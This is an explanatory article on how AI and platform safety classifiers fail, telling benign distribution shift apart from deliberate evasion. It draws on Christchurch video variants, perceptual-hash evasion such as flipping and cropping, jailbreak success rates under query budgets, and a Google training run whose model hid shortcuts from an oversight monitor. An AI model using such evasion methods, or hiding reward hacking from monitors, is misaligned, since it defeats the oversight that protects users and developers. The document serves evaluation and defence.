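# Benign distribution shift and deliberate evasion in failures of AI safety classifiers

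## What safety classifiers do and two causes of their failures

A safety classifier automatically labels content or behaviour as harmful or acceptable. Social media companies run safety classifiers on the pictures and videos people upload, and AI companies run them on the prompts users send to a language model and on the model's replies. All safety classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes that let harmful material through have two causes. One is that material changes in ordinary use, such as when people crop it, a phone compresses it, or somebody pastes it into the middle of a long document. The other is that some people deliberately change it until the classifier labels it acceptable.

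Both causes were at work after 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people in an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast it on Facebook Live. Within a week, Facebook vice president Guy Rosen reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed more than 1.2 million copies at upload, before anyone could see them, and about 300,000 more after they were posted.

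As Sonderby explained in *Update on New Zealand* (2019), Facebook hashed the original video, which means computing a compact numerical fingerprint from it, and its systems then automatically removed uploads that looked similar. Variants were harder to catch. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct ones, which Rosen traced to two groups of people. A "core community of bad actors" kept re-uploading edited versions "in ways designed to defeat our detection". A broader group made copies harder to match without meaning to. Some people filmed a television with a phone or shared recordings of their computer screens, and websites looking for traffic re-cut the footage into other formats. Rosen gave no figures for either group.

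Other accounts of the episode also leaned towards the first group. The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019) quoted Rosen on the bad actors and described people "outsmarting the technology". Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* presumed that the makers of the variants were "intent on spreading video footage of his violence". Three years later, after a shooting in Buffalo, New York, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body through which companies share hashes, counted about 870 visually distinct items, each a cluster of files that look the same or nearly the same. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) made the same inference, taking that number as a sign of "significant adversarial attempts" to produce variants. There may well have been such attempts, but the number of variants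 is not enough to show it, because bystanders with phones produce variants too.

Someone can want to spread a video without trying to get it past a classifier. One supporter of the killer filmed the footage on a television and posted the clip to spread it, but did not film it that way to fool the classifier. This is *benign shift*, a change in a classifier's inputs, or in the system around it, that nobody chose for its effect on the classifier's output. "Benign" describes how the change came about; the video is as harmful as before. *Deliberate evasion* is changing harmful content on purpose so that the classifier labels it acceptable. In May 2019, Facebook put $7.5 million into research at three universities. One of the research's two aims, according to Rosen (2019) in *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research*, was to distinguish "unwitting posters"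 from adversaries.

### How a score becomes a decision

Many safety classifiers produce a number, the score, and leave the verdict to a second step. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the system treats anything that scores above it as harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this out for classifiers that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. For a prompt *S* the classifier computes a raw number *f*(*S*), adds a constant *b*, and puts the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With a threshold τ, the rule is:

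label *S* harmful if σ(*f*(*S*) + *b*) > τ, and acceptable otherwise.

If the label is "harmful", the system can intervene, for instance with a refusal, instead of letting the model carry on writing.

A matcher of the kind Facebook used in 2019 uses a distance instead of a score. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release of one example, a photo matcher called PDQ, for others to use. PDQ turns each picture into a string of 256 bits and compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their strings differ. Unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions, as two random strings would. A difference of 30 or fewer is a good sign of a match. Filming a picture off a screen raises the count, and once the count passes the threshold, the matcher misses the copy.

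A threshold leaves room for two kinds of error. Take an invented day on which a classifier handles 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable prompts | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that the classifier labels acceptable, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable items that it labels harmful, here 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. The technical literature calls these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, more than half of the 1,890 prompts labelled harmful are acceptable, because acceptable prompts are so much more common. If the operator raises the threshold, the same classifier might miss 300 harmful prompts and raise only 99 false alarms, which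 would triple the miss rate to 30% and cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

Developers often limit false alarms first and accept the misses that result. Anthropic did so with a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a language model to give answers its safeguards are meant to prevent. For Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under set limits. On 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported 0.05% for its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). On a service with a million exchanges a day, these figures amount to 3,800 and 500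 refusals, presumably most of them to people who meant no harm.

False alarms also do harm. In *The safety penalty*, the security researcher David Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive AI models hamper defenders who are responding to an intrusion in real time. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, so he is not a neutral source, but his complaint fits Kramár and colleagues' finding that harmful cyber prompts look very much like the ordinary requests of people who defend networks. False alarms can also cause misses. Rosen worried in 2019 that a detector loose enough to catch a livestreamed shooting would also flag thousands of video-game streams, and that reviewers working through those could overlook a real shooting.

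Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either false positives or false negatives but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other. In November 2026, OpenAI released a detector for images of child sexual abuse, announced in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The company estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the new detector would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct, as OpenAI also reported.

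A system can use more than one threshold. For hate speech, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) describes automatic removal only where a post was identical or nearly identical to something reviewers had already taken down, or very close to a common attack. Human reviewers handled everything else the software flagged. Kramár and colleagues also use two stages, but both are automated. A classifier that uses little compute decides the cases with very low or very high scores and passes the uncertain middle, about 8% of prompts, to a large language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

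The Christchurch figures do not give a miss rate for the upload check. Of the 1.5 million copies Facebook counted, 300,000 (20%) got past the check, but a miss rate is a share of all harmful items, and Facebook could count only the copies it had found. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported copies still on the site a year later. According to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019), Facebook had removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack by the end of September 2019, 97% of them before any user reported them. That percentage also leaves out copies that nobody noticed, because it covers only content the company removed.

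### The main types of safety classifier

A *hash matcher* recognises copies of items that somebody has already judged harmful, so it cannot detect new harmful material. Detecting that requires a *media detector*, a trained model that classifies new images, video or audio. OpenAI's image detector is a media detector.

The other types deal with language models. A *jailbreak filter* checks for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some filters check only the prompt, while the one that Cunningham and colleagues describe also checks the model's answer as it is generated, in the context of the prompt. A *misuse classifier* checks for requests for help with a harmful activity, such as a cyberattack, whether or not they include an attempt to get around the safeguards. An *oversight monitor* checks an AI model's own outputs, reasoning or actions, such as the commands a software agent issues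 while working unattended.

An *activation probe* differs from these more in how it works than in what it looks for. It is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. The types overlap. DeepMind's probes are misuse classifiers, and Anthropic's newer jailbreak filter uses a probe for its first stage.

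AI companies now tie their release schedules to safeguards of this kind. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

### Distribution shift and adversarial inputs

Developers train a classifier on one collection of examples and use another to choose its threshold. The error rates they measure hold for similar inputs, but may no longer apply when the inputs in use come to differ from those examples, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. Facebook's detectors also failed to detect the original Christchurch broadcast. Rosen explained that such a detector needs many thousands of examples to learn from, and footage of this kind is rare. The video was unlike the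 training data, and as far as anyone has reported, the gunman did nothing to it to fool a detector.

A longer input can be enough of a shift to make a classifier fail. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score and takes the average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a score above zero counts as harmful, and that a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores +2 per token while harmless text scores −1. Alone, the passage averages +2. In a document with 9,900 harmless tokens, the average falls to (200 − 9,900) / 10,000, or −0.97. This dilution does happen in practice, and probes that the researchers had trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A lawyer who uploads a whole case file with one threatening letter in it dilutes the letter's score in the same way, without knowing that a probe exists.

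An *adversarial input* is one that somebody designed or picked because the classifier gets it wrong. It need not look unusual. The same long document would be deliberate evasion if it came from a person who had noticed that short requests get refused and long ones sometimes do not. Ordinary handling changes inputs without regard to the classifier, so only some of the changes happen to cause errors, whereas an evader searches for changes that cause errors and discards the rest.

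The selection matters more as attempts accumulate. Suppose one altered version in a hundred gets past the classifier. Someone who uploads a single re-recorded clip then has a 1% chance of getting through. Someone who keeps trying fresh versions has a chance of 1 − 0.99ⁿ after *n* attempts, or about 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred. This formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they seldom are. Similar versions tend to fail together, which lowers the chance, while a person who learns from each refusal has a better chance than the formula gives.

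### Why the cause matters for the repair

The usual remedies for benign shift are broader training data and better matching. Screen recordings of the Christchurch video had changed too much for the visual matcher, so Facebook added a system that compared soundtracks. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes needed both a different design and training on varied inputs to work across different kinds of traffic. Once such a repair works, it tends to keep working, because a compression algorithm does not change its output in response to a better classifier, and a person filming a television does not know that the matcher now compares sound.

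Evaders do respond to being blocked. People who were editing the Christchurch video to defeat detection had a reason to find out why their copies had stopped getting through and to alter the sound as well. Limiting the number of attempts helps against them. In the example above, a cap of ten holds the chance of success to about 10%. Action against accounts also helps, because it penalizes failed attempts. From May 2019, Facebook barred people from Live for set periods, such as 30 days, after a first serious offence. OpenAI now pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours when someone tries to find abusive material, and may close the account if the attempts continue. Measures like these would have done little about the people with phones, because there were many of them and most probably posted only once. They would also have punished some people who shared the footage to condemn it.

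Defenders also have to keep attacking their own classifier, a practice called red teaming, because adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work, as Cunningham and colleagues observe. The first version of their own system did well in earlier testing, but further testing found two classes of attack that evaded it, and Anthropic redesigned the filter. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming against the new version, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the new version resists the attacks those testers could find in that time, but weaker evidence that it will resist future attacks.

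A repair for one cause sometimes helps with the other. Soundtrack matching, for example, would also catch an evader's edit if the evader had left the sound alone. But Kramár and colleagues, whose new designs solved the problem of long prompts, report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

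## Deciding which kind of failure a test measures

If Kramár and colleagues had reported a single miss rate for long prompts and adaptive attacks together, it would have hidden the difference between the two. Readers need to know whether a miss rate estimates how often a classifier fails under benign distribution shift or under deliberate evasion.

### The benign miss rate and the attack success rate

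The *benign miss rate* is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses after ordinary handling. It is an average over items and over transformations, in which each transformation counts as often as it occurs in use. For *n* harmful items:

benign miss rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the share of items that undergo transformation *j* in ordinary use, and *m*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the classifier labels item *i* acceptable after that transformation and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to 1, and "no change" counts as a transformation.

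The *attack success rate at budget k* is the share of harmful items for which somebody gets a still-harmful version past the classifier within *k* tries. This person chooses the transformations and may look at the verdict on one try before choosing the next:

attack success rate at *k* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ(*k*)

where *s*ᵢ(*k*) is 1 if at least one of the first *k* versions of item *i* is both harmful and labelled acceptable, and 0 otherwise.

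The two can be far apart for the same classifier. Take these invented figures for a picture matcher:

| Transformation | Share of uploads | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 80% | 1% |
| Cropping | 15% | 4% |
| Filming off a screen | 4% | 20% |
| Mirroring | 1% | 60% |

The benign miss rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.04 × 20% + 0.01 × 60%, or 2.8%. An attacker who has seen the table mirrors every picture and gets 60% of them through with one try each. With four tries per picture, the attacker can use all four transformations and get between 60% and 85% through, depending on how often the other three work on pictures that the matcher still recognises when mirrored. Averaging the four miss rates equally gives 21%, which is far too high for ordinary uploads, because hardly anyone mirrors a picture, and far too low for an attacker.

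An attack success rate means little without the limits the attacker worked under. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) attacked PDQ, Facebook's photo matcher, with up to 5,000 queries per picture and a limit on visible changes. Their best method succeeded on 1% of pictures. They cite an earlier study that reached 73% under a similar limit on visible changes, but with up to eight million queries. Both results can be correct, and which one matters depends on how many queries a real attacker could make before somebody noticed.

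Comparisons go wrong for the same reason. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published result in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method in effect had 392 tries at each request and the other had one, so the figures do not show which method is better. They also consider the name "attack success rate" misleading, because the rate is the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeed, and a goal counts as reached however many attempts failed.

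Testers also have to check that a version that gets through is still harmful, and the result can depend almost entirely on that check. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak methods on three language models. Like Chouldechova and colleagues, they studied a model's own refusals rather than a separate classifier, but the measurement problem is the same. Putting requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a second language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English. Similarly, a safety classifier may let through garbled text or a picture reduced to grey blur, and this is not an error.

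The more attempts an attacker makes, the more a faulty check inflates the measured success rate. If the check wrongly accepts 1% of useless versions, an attacker who submits 100 useless versions of each item will appear to succeed on about 63% of the items.

The original items need checking too. In one collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Letting this prompt through is not an error, but it would count as a miss in both rates.

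### Average case and worst case

Researchers in image recognition have drawn a similar distinction. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average performance under changes that do not depend on the classifier, such as noise, blur or altered brightness. It defines adversarial robustness as worst-case performance under small changes tailored to the classifier.

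Both definitions need adjusting for safety classifiers. An average over a list of corruptions measures the benign miss rate only if the list matches what happens to content in use. The restriction to small changes keeps a picture of a dog recognisable as a dog, but evaders don't have to follow it. Someone who wants to spread a video of a killing can crop away half of it as long as the rest still shows the killing. The true worst case covers every change that leaves the content harmful, including changes nobody has thought of, so an attack success rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate.

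Average-case and worst-case errors are linked. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that adversarial inputs follow from image classifiers' errors on pictures with random noise. Simple geometry makes this plausible. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If random noise with standard deviation σ changes every one of them, the noisy picture is about √150,528 × σ, or 388σ, from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of such noisy pictures wrong, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, the nearest error is only about 2.3σ from the original, less than a hundredth of the distance to the noisy picture. Random noise rarely moves the picture far enough in that direction, but someone who searches for the direction needs only a tiny change.

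According to the paper, this means that developers would have to reduce errors under heavy noise to practically zero before they could achieve some kinds of worst-case robustness. It also means that random noise is a useful check on a claimed defence. Some defences only disrupt the calculations that attackers use to find errors, without removing the errors. Performance under noise can distinguish these from defences that work.

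For a safety classifier, the link means that a benign miss rate above zero is evidence that there are misses for an evader to find, but it does not indicate how hard they will be to find. The geometry describes noise in pixels, and there is no equally simple picture for reworded text. A lower average miss rate also does not guarantee a better worst case, as Kramár and colleagues found with their probes.

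### What the average leaves open

The average miss rate does not determine the attack success rate, even for an attacker who learns nothing from one try to the next. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of random variants, and an attacker submits 100 random variants of each item. If every variant of every item has the same independent 2% chance of being missed, the attacker succeeds on 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of items. But if the classifier misses every variant of 2% of items and catches every variant of the rest, the attacker succeeds on only 2% of items, the same as with one try.

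| Chance that a random variant gets through | Average miss rate | Items beaten within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every item | 2% | 87% |
| 4% for half the items, 0% for the rest | 2% | 49% |
| 100% for 2% of items, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

If the tries are random and the average chance per try is 2%, the result lies between 2% and 87%, depending on how the chances are spread over the items. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the general rule that the success rate within *k* tries is the average over all items of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is each item's own chance per try. They checked it against jailbreak attempts on several language models with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that all tries would fail shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the rule predicts. This chance, averaged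 over prompts, usually fell much more slowly, because a few prompts with very small chances of success per try accounted for most of the remaining failures.

The average success rate can stay the same while the spread of success rates across prompts changes. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on two versions of the language model Llama 2 under 49 different settings. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of the settings. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied considerably between settings, and was higher where more prompts had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. Repeated-sampling attacks rely on such small chances. By the stricter of the checks described above, Nguyen and colleagues counted no successes when Llama 2 answered 50 unaltered harmful requests once each, but successes on half of them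 within 100 answers.

The attacker's goal also matters. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts at one harmful request from attempts that each use a randomly drawn request. With random draws, the probability of at least one success in a given number of attempts depends only on the average chance per attempt. An attacker who has many abusive pictures and wants to get any one of them online can try 100 different pictures once each, with about an 87% probability of success in every row of the table. In the last row, trying 100 variants of a single picture would almost certainly fail.

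None of these limits holds for an attacker who learns. In the picture-matcher example, the average was 2.8%, but an attacker who knew about mirroring got 60% through on the first try.

Testers can at least record the result of each try on each item, which lets them see how the chance of failure varies between items and estimate the results of larger numbers of random tries. Schaeffer and colleagues found, using simulated data, that such forecasts were considerably more accurate than extending the curve of the overall rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if testers record only the overall rate, they often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards.

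### Selection as the criterion

Tests cannot be sorted by operation, with compression and cropping counted as benign and odd spellings and mirrored pictures counted as evasion, because the same operation can occur in both. An app that trims every picture to a square produces a crop, and so does a person who uploads thirty differently trimmed copies of a banned picture and leaves up the one that isn't removed. The two files may be identical. Official lists of operations don't separate the two either. An EU code of practice lists paraphrase and look-alike characters as typical processing, but both are also obvious things for an evader to try.

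The cases differ in how the crop was selected. The app cropped the picture without regard to any classifier, whereas the uploader kept the crop that the classifier missed. "Benign" and "attack" therefore describe how someone assembled a test set, and a tester cannot tell from a single file which label applies.

A study of Apple's NeuralHash shows why this matters. Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 as a way to find known images of child sexual abuse on people's devices before they upload them to iCloud. It turns a picture into a string of 96 bits. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac computer and measured how many of the bits change when somebody edits a picture. One set of experiments, which they present as evasion attacks, used edits that any image editor offers. They applied these at preset strengths to about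 1.28 million ordinary photographs and averaged the results:

| Edit | Average share of bits changed |
|---|---|
| Change of saturation | 1–2% |
| JPEG compression at quality 92 | about 2% |
| Rotation by one degree | more than 5% |
| Shift by 32 pixels in both directions | about 11% |
| Horizontal flip | 29% |
| Vertical flip | 37% |

Despite its name, this experiment has the form of a benign test, because it averages over many pictures and fixed transformations, and nobody looked at a hash to decide what to try next. A benign miss rate would also require knowing how often people make each edit and how many bits can change before the matcher no longer reports a match. Madden and colleagues count an attack as successful only when 30% of the bits differ, since most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by more than that. By this standard, light compression, which nearly every picture undergoes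 online, would hardly ever cause a miss.

An attacker could use the same table and would choose the flip in the last row. Struppek and colleagues conclude that flipping a picture is enough to evade detection in most cases, and they point out that a recipient can flip it back. This is a sound argument about attackers, but the experiment itself involves no selection, which happens when someone picks the flip from the results.

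They also ran attacks that selected changes for their effect on the hash. For each picture, a program calculated which small change would move the hash and repeated this step until the hash changed. It succeeded on all 10,000 pictures, after about five steps on average. But a single altered bit counted as success, so a matcher that tolerates small differences would still have recognised many of the altered pictures.

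### Hard cases

A test that uses copied jailbreaks is a static attack, because the person copying them did not select them. Whoever wrote them did, perhaps against another company's filter or a version that has since been replaced. Any attacker can copy, so the test gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the same number of tries. That bound becomes nearly useless once the developers have trained their filter on the same published examples. Running a whole list of jailbreaks on every request is still a static attack if the list stays the same whatever the verdicts, but the length of the list is then part of the budget. The attack becomes adaptive when somebody uses the verdicts to decide what to write or try next.

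Many harmful users may not try to hide their intent. If somebody asks in plain words for a program that encrypts other people's files for ransom, and a misuse classifier lets the request through, the miss belongs in the benign miss rate, under "no change". The user is malicious but did not word the request to evade the classifier. An evaluator who files the case under attacks will look for a trick, when the classifier needs better training on plain requests.

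Failures caused by slang are harder to classify. Drug users' words for drugs change over the years as other slang does, and a filter that covers only the old words fails through benign shift. If sellers invent a word because the filter deletes posts containing the usual one, they are evading it. A year later, thousands of people may use the invented word because everyone around them does. Most of them have never thought about the filter and aren't trying to evade it, but the word is still in use because it got past the filter. A test set of their posts measures a static attack if the word was invented to evade an older version of the filter. The word is also part of ordinary traffic, so a sample weighted by frequency should contain it. An evaluator who wants to measure both evasion and performance on ordinary traffic does best to report posts containing the word separately.

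Such a word could even spread without anyone trying to evade the filter. Suppose people choose at random among ten names for a drug, and the filter catches nine of them. Posts with the tenth stay up, newcomers learn that name from the posts they can see, and it eventually becomes the usual one.

Training can have the same effect on an AI model. In October 2026 Google described a case in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, had reached a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) present this as an accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the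 model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

An oversight monitor that relies on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine of them at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. Nobody wanted this, and the figures don't suggest that the model was trying to deceive anyone. The change was not benign shift as defined earlier, because training favoured reasoning that escaped the penalty, but it also lacked the purpose that deliberate evasion requires.

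For testing, such a case counts as an adaptive attack if the monitor under test supplied the penalty, because further training would keep exploiting whatever the monitor misses. If another system supplied the penalty, the monitor faces the equivalent of a static attack. Developers can't fix the problem by closing an account, as they could with a human attacker. Google's remedy is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

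### Intent as a rival criterion

An alternative is to classify failures by what the person intended. This fits ordinary usage and the definition of deliberate evasion, which includes the words "on purpose". Intent and selection usually give the same answer, because people who want to beat a classifier pick the changes they think will beat it.

Intent is the better guide when a company decides what to do about a person. It would be unfair to suspend somebody for using a word that sellers once invented to dodge a filter, or for posting an image that an app cropped. Intent also helps to predict who will try again after a refusal. A single upload may not show whether its form was selected for getting past the classifier, but a message such as "mirror it, they can't catch that" is good evidence of what the sender intended.

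A test is better classified by how its inputs were selected than by the intent of the people who made them. Intent is hard to establish from files, as the guesses about the Christchurch variants showed, but a tester can usually find out how a test set was put together. Intent can also be misleading in laboratory tests. Struppek and colleagues did not want to hide abusive images, and explicitly condemned people who do, but a company can learn as much about its matcher from their step-by-step attack as from a criminal's.

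Testers can also create a set of adversarial inputs when they only mean to collect difficult cases. To make a benchmark harder, they may keep only the examples that an existing classifier gets wrong. If they test that classifier on the set, its miss rate will be 100%, no matter how well it does in ordinary use.

### Labelling a test set

The criterion leads to a short procedure for labelling a test set as benign, static attack, adaptive attack or mixed.

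1. Remove items that were never harmful and versions that no longer are.
2. Find out how the remaining versions got into the set. If neither a person nor an automatic process chose, kept or discarded any of them for their effect on a classifier, the set is benign. Its miss rate is a benign miss rate only if each transformation is about as common in the set as in use. If not, weight the results first, as in the example of the picture matcher.
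3. If there was selection, find out what it relied on. Guesswork or the verdicts of a different classifier make the set a static attack, and an older version of the same classifier counts as different if its developers have retrained it since. Knowledge of the classifier under test, or verdicts from it, make the set an adaptive attack. Either way, state the budget.
4. If the set contains versions of more than one kind, label it mixed, split it and compute a rate for each part. If there is no record of where the versions came from, the set stays mixed, and its miss rate is an estimate of neither quantity.

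## Testing image and video classifiers against ordinary platform processing

For image and video classifiers, much benign shift comes from *platform transformations*, the changes that ordinary handling makes to a file, such as compression, resizing, cropping, screen recording and re-uploading. An evaluator can measure their effect in seven steps:

1. List what the platform and its users do to files.
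2. Measure how often each change occurs, and at what settings.
3. Apply the changes to harmful and acceptable originals, first singly and then in realistic sequences.
4. Where possible, upload the files to real services and download them again instead of simulating the processing.
5. Keep each original linked to its variants.
6. Check that each variant still deserves the original's label.
7. Report both misses and false alarms.

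Published benchmarks tend to skip the second step, so their averages are not benign miss rates as they stand.

### How processing affects detectors and matchers

Most large services process pictures in a similar way. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the service converts the file's format, shrinks the picture if it exceeds a size limit, applies an enhancement filter and saves the result as a JPEG.

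JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers, which measure patterns from coarse to fine. It then quantises each number, dividing it by a step size and rounding the result. With a step of 40, a value of 15 becomes 0.375, which rounds to zero, and the pattern disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and fine patterns generally get larger steps than coarse ones because people hardly notice when fine detail is lost.

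Many detectors of AI-generated images rely on fine patterns, such as the traces a generator leaves when it enlarges a small picture. Quantisation can erase these traces, which causes detectors to miss generated images. It can also cause false alarms on real photographs, because the software rounds each block of the image separately and leaves faint edges where blocks meet. Li, Tao and colleagues point out that these edges resemble the traces found in generated images.

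Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, which blurs the traces or changes their spacing. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged but shifts their positions. If someone trims three pixels from the left of a JPEG and saves it again, the new grid of blocks no longer lines up with the old one, and the second compression discards different details than the first did.

Hash matchers react differently. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation for one version of PDQ, Facebook's photo matcher, the software shrinks the picture, turns it grey, smooths it down to a 64-by-64 grid and computes 256 numbers describing the grid's coarse patterns. Each number becomes one bit of the hash, a 1 or a 0 depending on how it compares with the median. The same page says the matcher allows a difference of up to 31 bits. Every edit uses up part of that allowance.

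McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, measured how much. They made seven edits to each of 250,000 photographs and compared the hashes with those of the originals. Converted into bits, their results for PDQ are:

| Edit | Average bits changed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 | 3 |
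| Windows thumbnail, 96 by 96 pixels | 18 | 7 |
| Small watermark in a corner | 26 | 13 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 83 | 14 |
| Black border, 30 pixels wide | 101 | 15 |
| Mirroring | 127 | 6 |

Heavy compression hardly affects PDQ matching because it mostly discards fine detail that PDQ doesn't use. A small crop ruins the match because it moves everything left in the picture to a different place on the grid. The average distance for watermarked copies does not exceed 31 bits, but if the distances follow a bell curve, about a third of those copies would exceed it and be missed.

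Two edits can together prevent a match even if neither does so alone. Suppose a watermark flips 26 of the 256 bits at random and shrinking the picture flips 18. About two bits would flip twice and return to their old value, leaving a difference of roughly 40 bits, well over the limit. Real flips are not random, since some bits flip more easily than others, so testers have to apply the edits in sequence instead of adding up the results of single edits.

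Edits can also make unrelated pictures more alike. McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to unrelated photographs and found that the average share of differing hash bits fell from 49% to 33% for Blockhash, another matcher, but only from 50% to 48% for PDQ. An evaluator who compares altered copies only with their own originals would miss the added risk of false alarms.

Video compression also quantises blocks, but it stores many frames as differences from other frames, so the damage varies from one frame to the next. Users also trim clips, add introductions and change the speed. The video matcher that Facebook released with PDQ converts every video to 15 frames per second and then averages descriptions of the frames over time. A different frame rate should therefore matter little, but added or missing footage changes the averages. A test set for video needs both changes in frame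 rate and added or missing footage.

### Measuring what happens to files

A platform's operator can read the compression settings from its own software, but it is harder to find out how users alter files before uploading them. The altered copies that a matcher has caught are a misleading sample because they exclude the edits that defeat the matcher. Reviewers can avoid this problem by tagging a random sample of uploads for crops, borders, watermarks and screen recordings. If the sample contains too few harmful items, the evaluator has to assume that people alter harmful and acceptable files in the same ways, and should state this assumption.

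Outsiders can sometimes sample a platform's images too. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), a study of Twitter profile pictures, drew on a feed of a random 1% of public tweets. For its labelled examples, it uploaded real and generated faces as profile pictures and downloaded them again, so they went through the same processing as the pictures under study. Uploading them as profile pictures matters because a service may process a profile picture differently from a picture in a post.

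Uploading test files also reveals a service's settings. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, passed 60,000 images through each of three services and examined what came back:

| Service | JPEG quality | Resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 61 to 92, depending on the image | Reduces wider images to a width of 720 pixels |
| X | 87 | Reduces wider images to a width of 1,200 pixels |
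| Telegram | 85 | Reduces taller images to a height of 800 pixels |

X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. Services often revise their processing, so a table of these behaviors needs a date and rechecking before each evaluation. The researchers uploaded images through the services' APIs, whereas a phone app may compress an image once more before sending it.

Many tests use a single compression setting. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some detector studies tried only JPEG quality 90. On the usual JPEG scale, quantisation steps are about four times as large at quality 61 as at 90, so a detector could pass that test and still fail on many pictures from Facebook.

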